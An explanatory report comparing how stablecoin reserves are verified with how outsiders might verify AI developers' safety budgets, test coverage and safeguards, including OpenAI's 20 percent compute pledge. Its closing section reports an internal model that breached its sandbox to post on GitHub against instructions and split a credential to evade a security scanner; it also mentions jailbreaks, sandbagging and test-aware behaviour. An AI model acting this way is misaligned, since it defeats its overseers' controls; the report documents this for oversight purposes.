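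Federal agencies have to write the detailed rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed its rule in February 2026 and issued the final version on 21 October, after the statutory deadline of 18 July noted in Cahill's *Five Rulemakings in Ten Weeks*. According to Law360's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Rules*, the rule is more than 700 pages long and is likely to set the baseline for other federal and state regimes. It takes effect on 18 January 2027, the same day as the Act.

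The OCC and the Treasury will write separate rules on money laundering and sanctions, and as of October the OCC had not said when it would start taking applications, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). In June, the OCC's bulletin *GENIUS Act* (2026) proposed weekly and quarterly forms for issuers to complete.

### Whose standards should the accountants follow?

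The Act requires the firm that examines the monthly reports to register with the PCAOB, the audit regulator, but does not say whose standards the firm must follow. Johanns, an accounting professor and former PricewaterhouseCoopers partner-level risk manager, thinks this leaves a gap in oversight. The PCAOB says its power to inspect accountants' work doesn't cover proof-of-reserves reports. A firm could therefore register, examine a stablecoin's reports badly, and possibly face no action from the PCAOB. Readers may take registration as a sign of quality, although the PCAOB says it has nothing to do with quality.

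The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, wants regulators to specify its own standards, as does its affiliate, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents audit firms. Ho's *Accounting organizations urge banking agencies to specify AICPA standards for monthly exam* describes the letters they sent to the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The two groups argue that accountants already use these standards for stablecoins and that an examination under them gives the same level of assurance as an audit.

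Both groups have an interest in keeping this work under the profession's own rules. The choice of standards may matter less than it appears, because the PCAOB is updating its examination standards to keep them consistent with the AICPA's. The bigger difference is who inspects the accountants' work. Johanns thinks the PCAOB is well placed to do this, while the CAQ points to the AICPA's peer reviews.

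The OCC's proposal required the annual audits to follow PCAOB standards and be done by a registered firm. The CAQ said this was probably unworkable because the PCAOB has no authority over audits of private stablecoin issuers. The FDIC proposed to accept either set of standards. The OCC says its final rule incorporates or addresses the comments it received. But Congress sets the PCAOB's powers, so a banking regulator cannot extend them to reserve examinations.

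The letters also discussed whether issuers should name the banks that hold their reserves. The CAQ warned that if an issuer moved money between banks for ordinary reasons, readers might conclude that the first bank was in trouble. It suggested giving the type and location of each institution instead. The worry is reasonable, since a report could help start a bank run. But under that approach, Circle's January report would not have named SVB, and when SVB failed in March 2023, holders would have had no way to tell whether Circle used it.

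### Would the rules have prevented the March 2023 shortfall?

The Act probably would not have prevented the fall. Circle held its reserves in short-term government debt and bank deposits, both of which the Act permits, and it already published monthly reports examined by an accounting firm. A signature from its chief executive would not have changed the January report, which nobody has shown to be wrong. With a little over $40 billion in tokens, Circle would also have been below the threshold for compulsory annual audits.

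The rules on spreading reserves among institutions are more relevant. Orrick's *OCC Proposes Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act* (2026) sets out two versions from the February proposal. One had a general duty to diversify, with numerical limits as an optional safe harbor, meaning that an issuer that met them would satisfy the duty. The other made the same limits compulsory. The final rule may differ, but the proposed numbers give a useful test:

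- An issuer could have no more than 40 percent of its reserves at one institution. Circle had about 8 percent at SVB.
- At least 10 percent had to be available daily. Circle's cash at other banks came to about 20 percent.
- No more than half of the money available daily could be at one institution. SVB held about 29 percent of Circle's cash.

Circle would easily have met all three. Dechert's *GENIUS Act* explains that bank deposits count towards the 40 percent cap. An issuer with $40 billion in reserves could therefore have put $16 billion in a single bank and stayed within the cap. If that bank failed and the issuer lost the whole deposit, only 60 cents of reserves per token would remain.

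A much lower cap on the share of reserves at any one bank would reduce the loss if that bank failed. A 1 percent cap would limit the loss to a cent per token, but an issuer with 23 percent of its reserves in cash, as Circle had, would need 23 banks. The issuer could hold less cash instead, but Circle's bank cash fell by $7.8 billion that March as holders redeemed their tokens. With less cash, Circle might have had to sell government debt during a banking crisis.

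Enough capital would also help. Capital is the issuer's own money, which absorbs losses before token holders do. The OCC proposed a minimum of $5 million for newly established issuers, according to Latham & Watkins' *OCC Issues Proposal to Implement the GENIUS Act* (2026). Larger issuers may have to hold more, but Circle's deposit at SVB was 660 times that minimum.

Examining reserves on a randomly chosen day, as the CAQ suggests, would have made Tether's 2017 transfer much harder to arrange. It would have revealed little about the risk at SVB, because an accountant checking on almost any day before the run would have found the $3.3 billion there. Weekly filings could help if they list balances by bank and a regulator who sees a large balance at a weak bank acts in time.

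The proposed limits also measure liquidity in business days. An issuer could have ten percent of its reserves available every business day and still be unable to pay anyone from Friday night until Monday morning.

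## What would count as reserves behind an AI safety claim?

The nearest thing to reserves behind an AI developer's claim to take safety seriously is its safety resources, meaning the computing power, staff, tests and safeguards that it says it devotes to safety. No accounting standard treats these as reserves, so the comparison with stablecoins is an analogy, and parts of it fail. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call even the standards for outside assessment of AI companies "nascent" in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of leading developers. They add that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. The audit regulator's staff made a similar complaint about stablecoin reserve reports.

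### Three kinds of claim

A budget claim gives an amount of money, staff or compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Like a reserve report, the estimate covers a short period that the company chose. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

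Staff numbers are harder to find. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them how many technical staff worked in their safety research teams. In the answers printed in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai reported "10+", while OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no headcount.

A claim about test coverage concerns which models a developer tested and for which dangers. A developer might say it tested its new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. That claim can be true even if the developer tested a different version from the one customers use.

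A safeguard is a measure that runs alongside a model to prevent or detect harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions. Claims about safeguards concern which systems they cover. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors all its "standard" internal coding agents, which leaves open how many agents are not standard.

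The compute used to run a safeguard is easy to confuse with a research budget because companies state both as shares of compute. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to put 20 percent of its compute toward safety research.

### The five questions applied to AI

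The five questions about a stablecoin's reserves also apply to each kind of safety claim. The table gives an invented example of how each could fail.

| Question | Budget | Test coverage | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | A developer announces 1,000 chips for safety research, but 400 are still on order | A report lists a biology test, but nobody can find the results | Company policy requires a filter on a new product, but engineers never switched it on |
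| Is it the developer's own? | The safety team and the product team both count the same chips | A developer cites tests that another company ran on the model it started from | A cloud provider runs the filter and can change it without asking |
| Is it free to use? | The safety team has its chips, but managers have lent them to a training run until June | Outside testers found a flaw, but their contract stops them from warning customers | A monitor can flag a large customer's requests, but a contract forbids blocking them |
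| Can anyone use it in time? | The safety team asks for chips in March and gets them in May, after the model's release in April | Test results arrive a month after the whole company started using the model | A monitor reads an agent's actions overnight, but the agent can delete files in a minute |
| Is it enough? | The team gets all its chips, but they are enough for only two of its five planned studies | The tests cover biology and cyberattacks but not the model's ability to do AI research | The filter covers the chat app but not the coding tool |

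Ownership is the most awkward fit, because nobody owns a test result the way an issuer owns a bond. For a test, the checker should instead ask whether the result came from testing the model in the claim. Apart from ownership, a checker with access to the chip booking system, test records and safeguard logs could answer the first four questions reasonably well.

The fifth is much harder. The examples in the last row assume that someone has already decided how many studies, tests and filters are needed.

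### No agreed debt and no common unit

A stablecoin issuer with 40 billion one-dollar tokens in circulation owes $40 billion, and anyone can compare that figure with its reserves. Nobody has established how much safety work an AI developer owes, or to whom.

People have proposed very different amounts for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a developer divides its chips, cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan starts from 5 percent of all compute, as a modeling assumption and not a recommendation. The forum writer ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes 25 percent once models reach a certain score on a capability index. ptd bases this number on nuclear power plants, where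 safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. It's hard to see why a share of construction costs would also be the right share for AI research.

These percentages also refer to different totals. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, who want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that goes into making models more capable, give an invented example of what a company might disclose:

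| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Research and development that does little for capabilities | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the data later used for training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

Suppose that all of the 4 percent in the second row is safety research. The company could then accurately give any of four figures for safety's share of its compute. It could say 4 percent, or 6 percent by counting only research and development compute. It could also say 8 percent by adding the classifiers to safety, or almost 9 percent by also leaving idle chips out of the total.

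A developer can add up its compute, but if it has several generations of chips, it first has to convert their hours into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. There is no equivalent way to convert H100 hours into weeks of a researcher's time or completed tests.

Counting publications can give a misleading picture of a lab's safety research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety and other work. It found that the share of safety work was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. The paper acknowledges that its method counts every item equally, although an indexed paper and a post on a company's front page mean quite different things. Anthropic's share could have fallen simply because it began writing more about its products.

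### Resources are not results

A dollar in a stablecoin's reserve pays off a dollar of debt, but an hour of safety research may make a model much safer or have no effect. A developer can therefore deliver every chip it promised for safety research and still release a dangerous model.

The ideal unit would measure protection directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another economic model of AI development, does this by measuring safety knowledge, *S*, through its effect on hazard, the chance of a catastrophe per month. At a given capability and pace of development, knowledge multiplies the hazard by e^(−*S*), so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to *S* halves the hazard.

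In the model's fitted version, a month of research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If that rate held for a year, about 35 percent of the original hazard would remain (0.917^12). If each month of research added only half as much to *S*, about 59 percent would remain. The developer would have used the same amount of compute in both cases, so its budget report would look the same. Nobody knows the real productivity of safety research, and the model treats it as unknown.

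Timing also matters in Gan's model because knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. Two developers with the same yearly safety budget could therefore end up with different amounts of protection if one gains knowledge earlier.

### One test can't stand in for another

Safety tests can't replace one another the way dollars can. An issuer that loses a million dollars at one bank can cover the loss with a spare million at another, but no number of biology tests will show whether a model can break into a power company's network. The Future of Life Institute criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because its evaluations had no data on how well its models could do AI research. More testing in other areas could not fill that gap.

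So adding up or averaging tests can hide a serious weakness. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the institute's index, a C+, but its grades included a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers work on preventing catastrophic loss of control. Openness about a model's instructions doesn't help control the model. A list of what a developer did and didn't test is a more useful measure of test coverage than a total.

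Chips are much more like dollars. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use. A developer with such a pool can give a safety team more chips at short notice and take them away just as easily.

### Safety-washing

According to the SEC, TrueUSD's reports listed a slow-paying offshore fund as cash. An AI developer could similarly label work as safety when it mainly makes its models more capable, a practice called safety-washing.

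*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models score better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) simply because they are more capable in general. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated one capability score per model using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they measured how closely the models' ranking by safety score matched their ranking by capability. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 100 percent.

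Two benchmarks that researchers used to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, followed capability closely. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a 62.1 percent correlation. The capability benchmarks averaged 67.5 percent. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also correlated with training compute, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent respectively.

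This makes both scores poor evidence of safety work, because a developer could raise them without doing any. The properties they measure may still be valuable, since a more capable model may make fewer careless mistakes. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation of about zero.

The models in the study are now old, but more recent work also suggests that some safety properties are separate from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, finds that the two are only partly correlated. An agent can be good at using software tools and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Safety training reduced such weaknesses by much more than general capability gains would predict. Developers can therefore make safety improvements that they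 would not get just by building a larger model.

Budgets are harder to classify than benchmarks because a single project can serve both safety and capabilities. For example, a model trained to find mistakes in code could help people check the work of other AI systems and help the company train an AI that programs better.

Dean and Larsen would count this as capability work, because their category includes anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They concede that the category is hard to define precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather misclassify a harmless project as capability work than miss one that speeds up AI progress, because companies would have a reason to relabel their projects.

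Accountants have a similar habit of choosing the lower value for an asset when in doubt. The strict rule would leave some useful research out of a safety budget, so a developer would have less reason to fund projects that benefit both safety and capabilities. Some of the projects that remain might not be safety work either, because some product development also adds little to capabilities. A checker would still have to look at what those projects were for.

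### Does checking resources reward spending?

The best argument against the whole comparison is that it measures how much developers spend on safety. Suppose OpenAI found a way to monitor its agents equally well with half the compute. Its models would be just as safe, but its overhead would fall from 20 percent to 10, and anyone judging the company by its spending would think it had become less careful. A developer with a spending target could meet it by running pointless experiments. A small team with a good idea might achieve more than a large team without one.

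Supporters of checking resources can reply that the results are often impossible to measure. Nobody can count the catastrophes a safety team prevented, and Ren and colleagues showed that some popular measures of alignment mostly tracked capability. Until better measures exist, outsiders can at least find out whether the work happened. If a safety team received a tenth of the chips it needed for a study, the study probably didn't happen as planned, whatever the company published about its commitment to safety.

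This reply justifies checking whether a developer kept its promises, but not ranking developers by spending or assuming that the one with the largest budget has the safest models. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to much besides compute allocation, including the models' internals, governance records and interviews with staff.

When a safety result can be measured, it should count for more than the budget behind it. For example, a checker can test a filter by sending it a thousand dangerous requests and counting how many get through.

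## Can a promised safety budget be verified?

Outsiders can verify a promised safety budget if the developer says what total the percentage refers to, which work counts and when the compute is due, and then lets someone see the records. Measuring the compute is the easier part. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, says checkers can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety research was hard to check mainly because of its wording.

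### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new research team that would try to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than humans within four years. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

The words "secured to date" limited the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more chips. OpenAI did not say how much compute that was, or whether chips on order counted. Some readers thought the promise was much larger. For example, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 14* described the team as having 20 percent of OpenAI's compute.

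OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets. According to these sources, managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

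One of them added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1–2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a team that lost an argument over resources may not describe it neutrally. But the sources agreed that the team was short of chips, though they disagreed about when the trouble began. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, also wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

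It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise. The 2023 announcement said that OpenAI expected "many teams" to contribute, so other teams' work could count too. The four-year period also runs until July 2027. If OpenAI always meant to provide most of the compute in the last year, nobody could prove a breach before then.

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to keep its promise to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). If it was not doing so, they asked for the actual percentage. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding its commitment, NDTV reported. By answering yes, OpenAI avoided having to give a percentage.

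Kwon's letter also said that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. The line about many teams partly supports this. But the 2023 announcement assigned the compute to aligning superintelligence, and described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work to make current models safer, such as preventing misuse. If the promise covers AI safety in general, that existing work can count towards it.

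Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then left out the word "secured" when he wrote, in a post that NDTV reproduced, that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety. Read literally, this promise is far larger than the 2023 one, because OpenAI's total compute was growing.

### How much is 20 percent?

Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise, then uses 100 units in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. The table uses these invented numbers to show what share of each year's compute would go to safety under four readings of the promise.

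| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units for safety in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the last | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20 percent of all compute used each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

If the company gives safety 5 units a year, it keeps its promise exactly, but safety's share of compute falls from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. Over the four years, safety gets 20 of the 4,000 units used, or half a percent. Someone who understood the promise as a fifth of all compute would expect 800 units, 40 times as much.

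A company that leaves most of the compute to the last year still delivers the same 20 units, but they may do less good, because knowledge gained early protects more in Gan's model. A promise with this schedule is also the hardest to check, because for three years a company that plans to keep it looks the same as one that doesn't.

The New Yorker put the actual share at 1 to 2 percent in April 2026. If that is a share of all the compute OpenAI was using, it doesn't show whether the company was keeping its promise, because the company in the example would be at 1.7 percent in its second year and exactly on schedule. If it is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, OpenAI was well behind a schedule of 5 percent a year.

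A checkable promise would have given an amount instead of a percentage. OpenAI could have promised a certain number of H100-hours each year until July 2027 for projects on a published list, excluding the filters and monitors that run on its products. This unit would also have prevented OpenAI from meeting the promise with its oldest and slowest chips.

Many of the records needed to check OpenAI's promise probably exist, since the company set budgets every quarter and managers ruled on requests for more. The refused requests may be the most useful records, because they show that a team asked for compute and didn't get it. A low total could just mean that the team had few ideas that needed compute. Kahn's source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

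### What outsiders can count

Without those records, people have tried to judge safety budgets from what they can see, such as the number of staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of AI companies' staffing to suggest that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

If the estimate is about right, the field is small compared with the companies' spending. But a headcount can't show whether those people have the chips they need. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it, and an outsider would have counted the same number with or without the promised compute. Job titles are also a poor guide to how much safety work people do if they divide their time between safety and product work. Headcounts are better for spotting sudden changes, such as a company closing a team, although OpenAI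 reassigned the remaining Superalignment members and some may have continued similar work elsewhere in the company.

Publication counts have a different problem, which is incomplete data. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model for its January 2026 count and gave it only the publications' titles. One reader pointed out that the count had also missed a separate website, the only place Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. This omission could explain at least some of the apparent decline in Anthropic's share of safety work.

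Another commenter objected that AI companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes all of the safety work but only five of the capability projects. Safety then makes up 80 percent of its publications but only 20 percent of its research. Publications can prove that particular studies took place and let other researchers judge their quality, but they can't show safety's share of all the company's research, because most of the other work is unpublished.

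Securities filings are more promising because a company can be held legally liable for false statements in them. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The compute figures that drew attention were totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total for planned spending, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures presumably cover different contracts or periods.

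Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026 cannot show how much of such a total would go to safety. Six percent of $567 billion is $34 billion, but that figure would be meaningless because the estimate leaves out the compute that serves customers, and one week is weak evidence of spending over several years.

A lab's accounts can slightly narrow the range of what it might have spent on safety. Gan reports that, in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This gives a rough ceiling for what research of all kinds could have received, but a reader still can't separate safety research from the training of new models.

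Money spent on compute may also buy chips that a safety team can't use well. As Gan notes, Anthropic warned in its filing that it might be left with unsuitable leased or dedicated infrastructure if its needs changed.

### The cost of running a safeguard

In August 2026, OpenAI gave another figure of 20 percent, this time for the overhead of monitoring its own models. It had expanded the monitoring after models under test broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. OpenAI added that the overhead varied substantially between workloads.

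The last three words of that quotation are easy to miss. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the overhead as a 20 percent burden on "aspects of training". The headline on Constantin's report gave the 20 percent figure without the total it was a share of, though the article explained that it applied to what the monitoring covered. A hurried reader could conclude that a fifth of OpenAI's compute now went to safety.

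Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute and monitors 300 of them. If monitoring adds 20 percent overhead to that work, it uses 60 more units, which is less than 6 percent of the new total. If the company then doubles the work it monitors, monitoring uses twice as much compute, even if the company's researchers have learned nothing new about safety.

A monitor protects the company and others only while it runs. Safety research may produce nothing for a year, but anything it discovers can protect every later model. A company needs both, and its spending on one doesn't show that it is paying for the other.

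The difference matters for the 2023 promise. The compute used to run monitors probably doesn't count if the promise covers only work on aligning superintelligence, but it might if the promise covers all safety efforts across the company. In the earlier example, a company promised 20 units over four years and used 2,700 in the fourth. If it monitored a tenth of that year's compute at an overhead of 20 percent, the monitors would use 54 units, almost three times the whole promise, and none of that would be research. OpenAI's August post does not mention the promise or indicate that the company counts monitoring this way.

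### Proposals for a fixed share

Several people have proposed rules that would set safety's share of compute in advance or limit the share that goes to making models more capable. The most detailed plans come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for openly developing more capable models.

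The group would start with a much lower safety minimum, such as 5 percent of compute, so that little harm would result if companies used it all for capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results for everything they ran on this compute, apart from approved exceptions. They could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. A donation would be fairly easy to check, because the recipient could confirm that the compute had arrived and was usable.

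Dean and Larsen, on the same group's blog, propose limiting the compute used for capability research and letting companies choose how to use the rest. In their hypothetical example, capability research and development falls from 64 percent of compute to 19 percent. Serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent, and other research and development, which includes safety, rises from 4 percent to 11 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year.

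ptd's 25 percent for safety would apply from 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the share would then rise as models improved. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd cites an estimate that AI would surpass top experts at nearly everything at about 210 points, so the rule would begin shortly before then. ptd concedes that this is not enough, but thinks companies might actually agree to it.

Each proposal would need different records.

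| Proposal | Records a checker would need |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: minimum shares for customers and safety | Total compute; a log of all safety workloads, matched to published results and code; approved exceptions; evidence that work for "customers" does not feed back into training |
| Dean and Larsen: a cap on capability work | A log of every workload with its chip-hours, chip type, user and time; code and data for research jobs; whether a model's output goes into training; which workloads each monitor watches |
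| ptd: 25 percent from a set capability score | Scores for the company's best internal models as well as its public ones; total compute; safety compute under a fixed definition |

ptd's trigger brings its own difficulty, because a company could delay its obligations by reporting a low score. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might make models deliberately underperform on capability tests, although it thinks that auditors could probably detect this.

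The rules also differ in where the compute for safety would come from. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. If a company serves fewer customers, its capability research continues at full speed. If it cuts capability research instead, new capabilities arrive later and safety researchers have more time, but customers wait longer for better models. A safety minimum by itself allows either choice, so checking whether the rule had slowed capability research would require records of the compute used for safety, customers and capability research.

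In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. The 75 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a fast, poorly controlled transition. Gan finds a stronger case for cutting capability research if customer services are sacrificed more heavily or if capability research uses a larger share of compute.

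### Would a quota lead to relabelling?

A company that has to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety can meet the quota by doing more safety research or by labeling more of its research as safety. Relabeling is cheaper and need not involve lying, because many projects serve both safety and other purposes, and a manager under pressure to meet the quota will tend to count doubtful cases as safety. Dean and Larsen expect this kind of relabeling even without deliberate deception.

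Companies could also move capability work where it isn't counted. For example, a developer might pay another firm to generate training data using the developer's own model. The records would show this compute as serving a customer, even though the developer would use the data to train its next model. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data.

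The group mainly relies on publication to deter companies from relabelling capability research as safety work. If a company has to publish everything it does with its safety compute, it pays the full cost of any capability research it hides there but shares the benefit with its competitors. The auditor then only has to check that the company published the work, without judging each project's purpose.

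Requiring publication is a clever way around the problem of defining safety research, but some of the most useful work involves a company's best models and production code, which the company won't want to reveal. Strict publication rules could push researchers towards less relevant experiments, while generous exceptions would mean judging each project again. A company could also still fill its quota with cheap, uninteresting work, though outsiders could see that it had done so.

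Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest definition of capability work would include everything an AI company does. Companies couldn't evade that rule by relabelling their work, but they would get no credit for moving compute to safety. Any exception for safety research gives companies a reason to try to label their other work as safety research.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the work they don't count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute used for this work went to capabilities, the chance of picking at least one mislabelled project would be about 96 percent (1 − 0.9^30). If it were one fiftieth, the chance would be about 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognise from the company's own description that the project was mislabelled.

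Dean and Larsen say that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try hard to cheat. They think further auditing measures could keep the error within about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the margin is larger than the 4 percent that non-capability research receives in their first example. In that case, an auditor could confirm that capability research had fallen from 64 percent to 19 percent, but could not tell whether safety research had received 4 percent or 8 percent.

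## Were the safety tests run on the system now in use?

Outsiders often cannot tell. A developer can describe its safety tests accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of its product, because it may have tested an earlier version or changed the software around the model since the test. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Reserve reports have a milder form of this problem, since they can be weeks old when holders rely on them.

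Customers and employees use a deployed system, meaning a model together with the software around it. The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. The system also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), filters, and tools such as a web browser. A change to any of these can change what the system does, so a test result strictly applies only to the combination that the testers used.

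### Earlier versions

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and often give one to outside testers before training ends. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about o3, a 2025 model, the company said that testers had received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had also received an early version of the safeguards. The longest continuous access any outside tester had was two to three weeks.

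Testing a checkpoint before release gives the developer time to fix any flaws the testers find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also explains that biology and cybersecurity testers received versions with and without safety measures, so that they could assess the model's underlying capabilities. Those results are useful, but finding out how the released product responds requires testing that product.

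Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final versions unless it states otherwise, and it notes which of the two models Anthropic tested. Outside testers, however, received "different iterations of the model", for example with or without training against harmful answers, so readers have to check which version each outside result refers to.

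A fix can also make a test result out of date. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That may well be true, but AISI's finding applied to the earlier safeguards, and the public had only OpenAI's statement as evidence about the new ones.

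### The software around the model

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. Testing Mythos gives a better idea of what the weights can do, and testing Fable a better idea of what an ordinary customer gets.

Test results also depend on the system prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. A business that builds its own product on the model writes its own prompt, so its customers may not get the same improvement.

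According to a reader's summary in the Hacker News thread *System Card*, Fable 5, the version before 5.1, passed tasks in restricted areas to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. To find out what a customer would receive, a tester therefore had to test both models and the filter that decided when to use the older one.

A system's safeguards can change within days. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 11 June, it added a note explaining that the previous text had described "the initial version" of one group of safeguards, so a copy saved on the day of release has an outdated description of them.

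### A long-running model inside OpenAI

Employees usually get a new model before customers do, so its first real use may come before anyone has written the right tests. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had begun to do things that the company's existing tests had not captured. Staff were using the model on a limited, monitored basis at the time.

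In one case, OpenAI told the model to post research results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the project's own instructions, which called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. A sandbox, a closed environment for running software, was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then made the submission. In another case, a security scanner blocked an attempt to use a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed them.

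OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models generally gave up when they met such obstacles, and that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss what a more persistent model does. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

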